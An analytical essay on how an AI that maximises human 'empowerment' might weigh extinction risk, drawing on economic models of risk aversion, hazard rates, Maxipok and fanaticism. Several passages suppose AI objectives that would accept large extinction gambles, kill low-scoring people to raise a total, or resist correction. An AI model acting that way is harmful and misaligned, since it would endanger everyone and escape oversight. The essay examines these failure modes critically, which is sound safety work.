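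Growiec and Prettner then ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should tolerate. They assume that consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and by between 5% and 40% a year with one. They use four values of θ (0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2) and prefer those above 1, which most estimates of individual behaviour support. They include the lower values because the decision may fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies who are unusually willing to gamble. The table shows their results for 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year.

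| θ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction at takeover | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

With θ at 0.7, the planner would launch an AI that was certain to kill everyone in just over 20 years, because two decades of explosive growth would outweigh everything lost afterwards. With θ at 1.5, the planner would accept at most a 1.2% chance that the AI resists correction and kills everyone after 50 years, on top of a 0.003% risk at takeover. With θ at 2, the planner wouldn't accept any such chance. (In a further scenario, the danger mounts as the economy grows, and a planner with θ at 1.5 never launches.)

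When θ is 1, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That would cut consumption to an eighth, but at 30% annual growth, consumption would return to its original level in about seven years.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner accepts a higher immediate risk. This is true at θ = 1, where cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the limit on that risk from 45% to 88%. But at θ = 1.5 the same cut lowers the limit from 0.28% to 0.08%. When utility has a ceiling, ordinary growth eventually gets close to it, so a patient planner gains little by getting there sooner and has more to lose. Their companion paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, adds that extinction risk makes people impatient. A family line of constant size that doesn't otherwise discount the future will discount it at the yearly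 probability of extinction. The higher that probability, the less such a family would invest in preventing a later disaster.

Economists estimate θ largely from ordinary choices, such as how people spread their spending over time, but all of these results assume that it also describes humanity's willingness to risk extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory" and suggest that later models separate the two attitudes. Heitzig and Potham's formula for power already allows this. Designers could set the AI's attitude to extinction risk through the parameter ρ, which changes how the AI ranks gambles but not how it ranks guaranteed outcomes. They would have even less evidence than economists do, because nobody has estimated θ for empowerment.

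### The value of being alive matters as much as θ

At θ = 2, the acceptable risk is 4.9% in Jones's model and about 0.001% in Growiec and Prettner's. The models assume different growth and discount rates, but most of the gap comes from how they score death. Growiec and Prettner add no constant for being alive and give death the same score as bare subsistence, which they set at C = 1. Empowerment is scored in the same way, with 0 bits both for the dead and for people with one attainable goal.

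Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people start with consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, equivalent to 15.5 bits. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, subsistence would then be less than a dollar a year. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption at θ = 1.5 and 47,000 years at θ = 2, compared with six in Jones's work. Using Jones's value instead in the 30% growth scenario raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16% at θ = 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% at θ = 2. So the near-total refusal of risk that Growiec and Prettner find doesn't follow from a high θ alone.

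Jones's method has the opposite fault. If life at average American consumption is worth six times that consumption and θ is 2, utility reaches zero at a seventh of the average, or about $5,700 a year. If θ is 3, it reaches zero at about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that, and the formula scores them as worse off than dead. No single value of θ above 1 seems to give an average life a plausible monetary value while keeping poor people's lives above zero. Setting zero at bare subsistence instead makes the monetary value of an average life extremely high.

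The same problem affects the inequality-averse total. Its limit of one in a million for people with 20 bits is so low because 0 bits scores so far below 20. Suppose the designers copied Jones and made life at 20 bits worth six times the value that θ = 2 gives a proportional gain in options. The break-even risk for one more bit each would rise from 5 in 10 million to 7.7%. But anyone with less than about 17 bits would then score below a dead person, and the AI could raise its total by killing them. I'd prefer the excessive caution of the original total.

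Regulators can avoid choosing θ by not converting risk into benefits. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company under a cap on its monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for each advance. In the scenario, which relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed carries a 75% risk. The company could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow the original development path later, when its computing supply has grown and the path needs a smaller share of it. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet both the cap and the deadline, an 8% risk remains and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Gan reports these two figures without combining them, so someone still has to decide whether an 8% risk is acceptable.

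### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The models discussed so far assign extinction a finite utility. But when θ is 1 or more, utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that this unbounded fall can cause serious problems even when total ruin is very unlikely.

Weitzman (2009) uses climate change as his example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Scientists have limited data on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, so they can't exclude extreme values. The probabilities therefore have a "fat tail", meaning they fall slowly as outcomes get worse. Weitzman's rough guess, which he calls wildly uncertain, was that if governments tightened policy only gradually, there was a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

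The value of an extra dollar rises much faster than these probabilities fall. If θ = 1, each halving of future consumption doubles the value of the next dollar. If the chance of n halvings also shrinks in proportion to 1/n⁴, ten halvings contribute 1,024 / 10,000, or about 0.1, to the expected value of a dollar, twenty contribute about 6.6, and forty contribute about 430,000. The sum has no limit, so in theory people today should give up any amount they have to pass on one small, certain gain to the future. This result, the dismal theorem, holds whenever relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.

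Weitzman didn't think people should pay an infinite amount, so he capped the sum using something like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation as a whole. The answer depends heavily on that value. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts replies to the theorem into three groups. Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, argue that it matters little for policy. If the first dollar passed to the future has infinite value, they argue, that shows only that people should pass on more than one dollar, and the best amount can still be finite. Millner objects that this assumes the sacrifice is certain to reach the future. If a policy only makes catastrophe less likely, the value can again be infinite. Under one common assumption about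 climate damage and one published estimate of the tail, it is infinite when θ is above 1.5, unless the policy also thins the tail.

Other critics dispute the fat tails. Millner also finds this unconvincing, because the theorem can be extended to meet the objection. He accepts the third reply, that constant relative risk aversion is the wrong curve for consumption near zero. A more general family of curves gives finite answers that barely depend on the tail for plausible settings. But this leaves open how bad a society should consider a catastrophe. Millner shows that a social total can lack a lower limit even if every individual's utility has one, because a vanishingly small group of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

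The theorem does not apply to the downside of the simple total of bits, because nobody can have fewer than 0 bits. Designers could reintroduce the problem if they added a second logarithm to make extinction count for more.

### The logarithm of the total

If the AI maximises the expected logarithm of humanity's total bits, it still ranks guaranteed outcomes by their total, but it treats every halving as an equal loss, whether from 160 billion bits to 80 billion or from 40 bits to 20. Extinction is worse than any finite number of halvings, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

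A project with extinction risk p would score

(1 − p) × log(168 billion) + p × log(0)

which is minus infinity for any p above zero. A risk of one in a trillion scores the same as a risk of 99%. Doing nothing also carries some risk, from asteroids if nothing else, so all real options tie. This isn't freezing, since the AI has no more reason to refuse a project than to accept it. It couldn't even prefer a vaccine to a doomsday weapon. If its model happened to round some tiny risks down to zero, it would choose only among those options, and a rounding error would settle the matter. The designers could tell it to break ties by picking the option with the lowest extinction risk, but then it would freeze.

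A floor fixes this. If extinction counts as though one survivor with 20 bits were left, the break-even risk for one more bit each is

p = log(21/20) / log(168 billion / 20)

or about 0.2%, compared with 4.8% under the simple total. The figure moves with the floor, though slowly.

| Total that extinction counts as | Break-even risk for one more bit each |
|---|---|
| 10,000 survivors with 20 bits each | 0.36% |
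| One survivor with 20 bits | 0.21% |
| One survivor with 1 bit | 0.19% |
| 10^(−100) bits | 0.02% |
| Nothing | None: all risky options tie |

The designers would need a floor of about 10^(−21,000) bits to bring the break-even risk down to one in a million. The break-even risk changes this slowly with the floor only under the logarithm. If they applied the θ = 2 curve to the total instead, the break-even risk would be 6 in a trillion with a floor of one survivor and 10,000 times higher with a floor of 10,000 survivors, so Weitzman's worry about depending on one arbitrary number would apply in full.

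With one survivor as the floor, the rule has two attractive features. It gives a shared one-in-a-million risk of death about 23 times as much weight as 8 billion separate ones. It also matches Parfit's judgment about his two wars without counting anyone who isn't born yet. A war that kills 99% of people lowers the score about a fifth as much as extinction does, so killing the last 1% is about four times as bad as killing the first 99%. The drawbacks are that a lone survivor adds nothing to the score and that population size no longer cancels out. If all of humanity were a village of 800 people, it would accept a risk of 0.7% for the same gain.

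The rule still has no ceiling. It would accept a 50% chance of extinction if success multiplied everyone's bits by 8 billion.

Designers could take the logarithm of all the bits that people will have from now on, instead of the total at one moment. The floor would then depend on the time between the decision and extinction, rather than on a number the designers choose. Extinction tomorrow would still leave one day of human power in the sum, so the score would be finite. With a million-year future, the break-even risk for one more bit per person would be about 0.25% if extinction came after a day and 0.35% if it came after a year.

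## Does counting extinction as zero favour standing still?

Humanity could die out even if the AI declines a risky project, because nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already exist. Most of the calculations so far leave out this risk, so in them scoring extinction as zero can only count against change. When the risk is included, the zero also counts against doing nothing. If later years count as much as the present, the total can even favour a project with a nearly 90% chance of ending humanity, as long as success makes the survivors ten times safer. If later years are discounted by 1% a year, the project is favoured only when that chance is below about 8%.

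### The hazard-rate formula

The hazard rate, h, is the probability of extinction per year while a given state of affairs lasts. Suppose h stays constant and humanity scores v in each year that it survives. The chance of surviving t years is about e^(−ht), and adding up v × e^(−ht) over all future years gives

expected total = v / h

With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect the equivalent of 1,000 more years at today's 160 billion bits, or 10,000 years if the risk is 0.01%.

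Now suppose a project ends humanity at once with probability p, and otherwise lowers the hazard permanently to h′ without giving anyone extra bits. The AI accepts if (1 − p) × v / h′ is greater than v / h, which means

p < 1 − h′/h

Cutting the hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% therefore justifies a one-off risk of up to 90%. The yearly score v cancels out, so this limit doesn't depend on how much power people have.

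If the AI also discounts later years at a rate d, the future shrinks for two reasons, and the expected total becomes v / (h + d). The condition is then

p < 1 − (h′ + d)/(h + d) = (h − h′)/(h + d)

With d at 1%, this is 0.0009 / 0.011, or about 8%. With d at 3%, it is 2.9%. Counting only people who are alive today has a similar effect, because their deaths reduce how much of the future counts. If they die at a constant 2.5% a year, and so live another 40 years on average, the limit is about 3.5%.

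If standing still is perfectly safe, h is zero and no project can lower it. The AI's only reason to take a risk is then to give people more bits. So scoring extinction as zero favours standing still only if standing still is safe.

The inequality-averse total gives the same 8% when its three parameters are 1 and the dead stay in it with 0 bits. The relevant quantity for a safety project is the gap between a living person's score and a dead person's, which cancels out just as v does. An AI that would refuse a two-in-a-million risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited power would therefore accept an 8% risk in exchange for a safer world.

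Under the simple total, one more bit per person would also justify raising the hazard from 0.1% to 0.105% a year without discounting, or to 0.155% with 1% discounting.

### How dangerous is standing still?

Natural causes probably account for little of the danger of extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, derive an upper limit on the natural risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were one in 14,000 a year, our chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they consider a rate that high practically impossible. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10%, so they think the true rate is likely to be lower. The genus *Homo* has survived for about 2 million years, which lowers this likely limit to one in 870,000. Because the method uses only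 survival time, it covers natural dangers nobody has thought of.

Only a species that survived can look back on its record, which might make the record misleading. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by assuming that early humans became capable of science through a chance event. However rare they make the event, the limits rise by less than a factor of two. If extinction had been common, the few species that reached science would mostly have reached it early and would have only a short record. The record would be uninformative if science always took nearly 200,000 years to develop, but they find that implausible. Signs of modern behaviour appear in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

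If the only danger were a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, an AI that discounts the future by 1% a year would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most about one in 8,700 to remove that danger completely.

We have no comparable record for dangers that people have created. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. Applied to those 80 years, the same method shows only that a hazard above about 3% a year is unlikely. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would survive 80 years 92% of the time, so our survival so far barely distinguishes that hazard from zero. The dangers also change as technology does, so even a long record might be a poor guide to the next century.

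Estimates therefore depend on judgement. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes, though nobody knows whether that fraction is right. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by then, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. These figures are hard to compare because they describe different events. The hazard of 0.1% a year in the examples above comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change and is often cited.

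### Lasting dangers and dangerous steps

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks, which people face for as long as they remain in some situation, from step risks, which they face when they move from one situation to another. Step risks are also called transition risks. Asteroids are a state risk for a civilisation that can't deflect them, because it faces about twice as much risk from them in 200 years as in 100. Launching the first AI that is far more capable than humans is a transition risk, because the danger comes from the launch and doesn't grow just because people wait. In the hazard-rate formula, h is a state risk and p is a transition risk.

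One technology can involve both. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two hazards, one from running AI systems at their current level of capability and one from rapid jumps to a higher level. A pause in development stops the hazard from jumps at once, while the hazard from existing systems continues but falls as safety research advances. In the main scenario, development without a pause has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each source contributes half of the cumulative hazard. Removing all the risk from jumps would therefore still leave a 50% chance of catastrophe. These figures are based on assumptions rather than measurements, and "catastrophe" in the model includes losing control of AI as well as extinction.

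A pause lowers total risk if safety research during it removes more future danger than people face while waiting. In one set of results, Gan finds that a pause works best if it starts about nine months into development, when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points. Starting that late is feasible only if regulators tolerate a high monthly risk, and the much stricter cap in the main scenario rules it out.

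### Does faster growth make humanity safer?

Most technologies have smaller effects than advanced AI, but together they change the hazard rate. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that total risk is typically lowest when the rate of technological growth is above zero, and that this safest rate could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

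Their argument is based on how long humanity spends at each level of technology. Suppose the next 200 years of development, at the current pace, carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. Humanity then has an 82% chance of surviving them. If development goes twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the same progress takes 100 years and the chance rises to 90%. Faster development also makes humanity safe sooner, provided that the risk falls towards zero as technology advances. If it never does, extinction is eventually certain at any speed. Freezing technology at a level with any lasting risk also makes extinction certain eventually.

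The other part of the argument is that the hazard should eventually fall as people get richer. In a 2024 draft that sets out the model in detail, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who can give up consumption to make technology safer. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. In the model, the hazard rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists have proposed for pollution.

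Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on θ, the parameter that sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. If θ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If θ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. At exactly 1, it falls in inverse proportion to elapsed time, which is too slow to prevent eventual extinction.

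The simple total corresponds to θ = 1. If power took the place of consumption in this model, an AI that maximised a discounted simple total would keep making humanity safer, but extinction would still be certain eventually. With the draft's settings for growth, discounting and safety, the chance of survival would eventually halve each time the elapsed time doubled. The inequality-averse total with ξ at 1 corresponds to θ = 2, so an AI that maximised it would leave humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. The curve that makes an AI refuse gambles for more power also makes it give up more power for safety.

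Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with θ at 1.5 and a current hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off risk of just over 1% from the jump itself would cancel that gain. Slow growth isn't enough for survival, because with these settings technology has to advance faster than the fifth power of time.

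The argument is weaker for transition risks. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, as in Jones's model, the total risk doesn't depend on how fast inventions arrive. If doubling the pace of development multiplies the yearly hazard by four, perhaps because dangerous experiments interact, then a given stretch of development takes half as long but has twice the cumulative hazard. Stopping completely would avoid the dangerous inventions, while slowing down would only postpone them. According to passages from the 2025 version quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary by the business newsletter 2PM, such effects can limit the safest growth rate, but this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

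Faster development leads a good planner to spend more on safety, which can offset some of the transition risk. But this depends partly on having safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than ones that every laboratory needs separately, such as protective equipment.

The basic result also assumes that every technology speeds up equally, vaccines as well as the tools for engineering pathogens. If protective institutions improve at a pace that technology can't speed up, faster growth can make extinction certain where humanity might otherwise have survived. The model also assumes a planner who makes the best possible trade between consumption and safety, which real governments and companies may not do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger from human-level AI depends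 on market structure, resource constraints and institutions as well as on technical factors.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

Eventual extinction may be certain both in a low-technology world with a tiny constant hazard and in an advanced world with a larger one. The low-technology world can still have far higher expected total empowerment, because that total is v / h. For an AI that maximises this total, the eventual extinction of a stagnant world is therefore not enough to show that it should avoid stagnation. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on the Progress Forum, describes the choice as one risk against another and accepts that progress may be more dangerous in a given case.

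### Why lasting danger makes safety worth less

David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that safety work can be less valuable when humanity is in greater danger. He starts with a model from Ord, in which every century is worth v and carries the same extinction risk, r. The value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is the hazard-rate formula in steps of a century. The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

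In this model, surviving the current century is worth v / r, counting the century itself and everything after it. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f lowers the probability of extinction by f × r, so it is worth f × v, whatever r is. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth half a century, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth 5% of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%. It is worth less at the higher risk because humanity is then more likely to go extinct soon afterwards anyway.

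This is consistent with the 90% break-even risk, which came from lowering the hazard permanently. Removing a 0.1% hazard for a single year is worth only one year of everyone's bits. To do that, an AI maximising the undiscounted simple total would take at most one bit from everyone for 20 years.

Thorstad finds that safety work is extremely valuable mainly if the time of perils hypothesis is true, meaning that risk is high now but will soon be very low. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, assuming later centuries have a 20% risk until the dangerous period ends.

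| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser and more united, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Merging all countries into one state would therefore multiply the number of people those countries' governments care about by at most 20. He thinks this would make reducing extinction risk at most 20 times as important to them, which is much less than the hypothesis requires.

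Thorstad also criticises a 2020 version of Aschenbrenner's model, in which consumption creates the danger. He argues that most of the risk comes from technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that could deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. In the later model, technology itself raises the hazard, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism. It doesn't answer Thorstad's objection that countries tend to underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period by managing other risks, which matters most for an AI with this kind of project.

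Even a small constant risk makes a very long future unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk per thousand years, which leaves humanity a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. But the risk may be lower than Thorstad's pessimists think. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggests that Stern's estimate of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. A known risk of 0.018% a year would give the same expected future, and that rate is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

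The same averaging can give a lot of influence to unlikely possibilities. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the hazard is 0.1% a year and a 1% chance that it is one in 870,000 a year. The first possibility adds 990 years to the expected length of the future, and the second adds 8,700. An AI that didn't discount the future would base its decisions mostly on a possibility it considered very unlikely.

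### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Designers could instead ignore the total and have the AI maximise humanity's chance of avoiding disaster. Bostrom has proposed a similar rule of thumb, called Maxipok, for people who want to do good impartially. They would maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He counts premature extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes, so survival under a terrible and permanent dictatorship wouldn't be OK.

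An AI that followed Maxipok would accept no extinction risk to give each person one more bit of empowerment if the outcome would be OK anyway. It wouldn't necessarily stand still, because it would accept a risk that prevented a larger one. The largest risk it would accept depends on how far ahead it looks. To cut the yearly extinction risk from 0.1% to 0.01%, it would accept a one-off risk of up to 8.6% if it maximised the chance of surviving the next century, or up to 59% if it maximised the chance of surviving the next thousand years.

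*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, objects that futures in which humanity survives can differ greatly in value. In its main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase control over citizens, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. Maxipok favours the world government. But if survival without it is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95.

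This result depends on the danger being temporary. If the 1% risk returned every century, an undiscounted total would be higher under the world government as long as that government permanently cut the risk below 0.95%, because the longer expected future would make up for the 5% loss. With a 1% annual discount rate, the total would be lower under the world government even if it removed the risk forever.

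The answer also depends on how the AI counts power. Suppose the loss leaves everyone with 19 bits instead of 20. An AI using the simple total would agree with Forethought and accept the world government only to avoid a one-off extinction risk above 5%. An AI using the inequality-averse total, with its parameters at 1, would accept it to avoid a risk of one in a million.

Bostrom defends Maxipok by arguing that likely futures tend to be either very good or very bad. One reason to think so is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Another reason is that the best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to them matter. Forethought is undecided about this, but argues that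 groups could divide up the resources of space and use them differently, so a future could have almost any share of the best possible value.

A different defence is that only extinction is permanent, but Forethought argues that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. Groups that settle other star systems might also be able to hold them forever, because attacking across such distances would be difficult. Forethought thinks some permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely to begin this century as extinction is to occur.

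The inequality-averse total nearly divides futures into good and bad, as Bostrom does, because it gives very little weight to lost options as long as people keep a moderate number. In the version that scores extinction as zero, a world where everyone has 10 bits gets 99.9% of the highest possible score, so the AI would behave much as it would under Maxipok. The simple total gives that world half the score of a world where everyone has 20 bits. Neither total would count the loss of cultural and moral diversity under a world government unless people also lost options.

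## Can any rule avoid both freezing and recklessness?

No rule can avoid both completely. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) proves that any consistent ranking of gambles has one of two faults. Either it sometimes refuses a tiny added risk however large the prize, or it gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. But a rule can refuse some tiny risks without freezing at today's level of power. Designers can write one that accepts moderate risks at that level and never gambles everything. An AI following it would become more cautious as people gained power, and would eventually freeze.

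### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. The person accepts, and the devil keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

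Every trade looks like a good one, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. A rule for ranking the tickets can respond in three ways:

- A timid rule refuses a trade somewhere along the chain, and would still refuse it if the prize were larger by any factor.
- A reckless rule ranks the last ticket above the first.
- A non-transitive rule ranks each ticket above the one before, but doesn't rank the last above the first.

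Any rule must be timid, reckless or intransitive. If a rule isn't timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slight cut in probability. A series of these trades can start from a certain good and bring the probability down to any level above zero, with the rule ranking each new gamble above the last. If its ranking is transitive, it also ranks the final gamble above the certain good, which makes it reckless. The argument doesn't assume that anyone maximises expected value. It also applies to an AI that starts with 160 billion certain bits and considers projects that each multiply humanity's total by ten at a 0.1% risk of extinction.

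Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitive rules aside. Such a rule would be hard for an AI to use. If the rule ranked each ticket above the one before and the first above the last, the AI would always prefer some other ticket to the one it picked.

### Ceilings on the score

A bounded rule is one whose score can't rise above some ceiling. If an AI ranks gambles by their expected score, a bounded rule is timid and an unbounded rule is reckless. Suppose that extinction scores 0 and the score has no ceiling. A one-in-a-million chance of survival then beats today's world if the prize scores more than a million times as much, and some prize always does. If today's world instead scores s and the ceiling is M, the highest extinction risk that any gain can justify is

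1 − s/M

If today's world scores 99% of the ceiling, the AI would refuse every extinction risk above 1%. The same limit applies to the combined risk from a series of projects, provided that declining them is safe. The AI accepts a project only if it doesn't lower the expected score, which can't exceed the chance of survival multiplied by the ceiling, M. Humanity's chance of survival therefore stays at or above s/M, where s is today's score, however many projects the AI accepts. The one-in-a-million ceiling of the inequality-averse total is an example of this limit.

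A ceiling makes an AI timid only about the kind of gain that the ceiling limits. One version of the inequality-averse total scores each living person between 0 and 1 and leaves everyone else out. An AI using it would refuse to take a two-in-a-million risk of extinction to make everyone all-powerful. But the total has no ceiling if the population can grow, so the AI would be reckless about population growth, accepting an extinction risk of up to 50% to double the number of people.

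A physical limit on the prizes doesn't help much either. If humanity's total could grow at most a billionfold, the simple total would still justify a 99.9999999% risk of extinction for a chance at that growth.

Timid rules don't have to freeze straight away. Suppose designers score humanity's total as 1 − 0.01^T, where T is the total divided by today's 160 billion bits. The ceiling is 1, and today's world scores 0.99.

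| Humanity's total | Highest extinction risk that any gain can justify |
|---|---|
| Half of today's | 10% |
| Today's | 1% |
| Twice today's | 0.01% |
| Three times today's | 1 in a million |
| Five times today's | 1 in 10 billion |

At today's total, the AI would accept a 0.2% risk for one more bit per person, compared with 4.8% under the simple total. That level of caution seems reasonable, or at least not absurd. But once humanity's total had tripled, the AI would be as cautious as one using the inequality-averse total would be today. A higher ceiling only postpones this, because the closer the score gets to any ceiling, the less there is left to gain. Designers could keep resetting the ceiling so that the current total always scores 0.99, but the AI could then accept a 1% risk repeatedly, and 69 such risks would reduce humanity's chance of survival to 50%.

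### A 51% chance of a second Earth

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*). Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

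Bankman-Fried first asked to assume that the two Earths would never interact, since people from the first might otherwise have settled the second anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know the offer was real but, leaving that aside, he was willing to play. When Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

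Each round multiplies the expected total by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. After 20 rounds the expected total is about 49% higher than at the start, but the chance that anyone is left is 0.51^20, or about 1.4 in a million. The whole expected value comes from that unlikely case, in which there are just over a million Earths. Every further round adds another 2% to the expected total, so an AI that maximises the simple total never has a reason to stop, and if it can go on playing forever, it is certain to end humanity.

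An AI maximising the simple total would take this bet because a second Earth doubles the number of people. If success instead doubled each person's options, the break-even risk would be 4.8% and the AI would refuse. An AI using the bounded score in the table would refuse both bets.

When Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud in March 2024, he described him as willing to flip a coin on the survival of life on Earth (quoted in Cowen 2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*). Many people would share the judge's alarm, but alarm alone doesn't show where the reasoning behind such a bet goes wrong, and some philosophers think the reasoning is sound.

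### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defends nearly the same attitude that Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Fanaticism is the view that for any certain good and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of success is better than the certain good if its finite prize is large enough. In Wilkinson's main example, someone can spend $2,000 either on bednets that are certain to save one life or on research into running blissful minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Fanaticism favours the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

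Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive but distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These are fair reasons for distrust, but many people in the second study took a small chance of harm too lightly, and the same mistake would make them too willing to risk extinction.

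Wilkinson also answers an argument from Bradley Monton. People often defend maximising expected value on the grounds that gains and losses average out over many independent gambles. Monton objects that we live only once, and not for long enough to average out the rarest prizes. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many agents, so even fanatical choices turn out well eventually. This reply works badly for extinction, because averaging requires that later gambles still happen after a loss, and a loss in Cowen's game ends everyone's gambles. Wilkinson adds that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but their successes would not help an AI that counts only human power.

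Wilkinson argues mostly from what people have to accept if they reject fanaticism. For example, they may have to give up scale independence, the principle that multiplying every prize by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. The bounded score in the table violates it. If humanity's total were a tenth of today's, the AI would accept a 10% risk of extinction for a chance to double it, but it refuses the same bet now. Wilkinson grants that this would be sensible for money, because a person's first dollar does more good than their hundredth, but he thinks it makes no sense for moral value, since one more unit of value is by definition worth one unit. Bits aren't units of moral value, though, so designers can reasonably hold that a person's second million options matter less than the first million. It is harder to argue that the second 8 billion people matter less than the first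 8 billion.

Another problem is that the ranking can depend on things the AI can't affect. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection, because a decision made today shouldn't depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas give a version that applies to every timid rule, if the goods in question count equally wherever they occur. Suppose a galaxy beyond our reach is equally likely to be empty or to contain ten times as many people as Earth, each with 20 bits. An AI using the score in the table must choose between adding a second Earth if the galaxy is full and adding one person if it is empty. It chooses the one person, because if the galaxy is full, the total is already so close to the ceiling that 8 billion more people add almost nothing.

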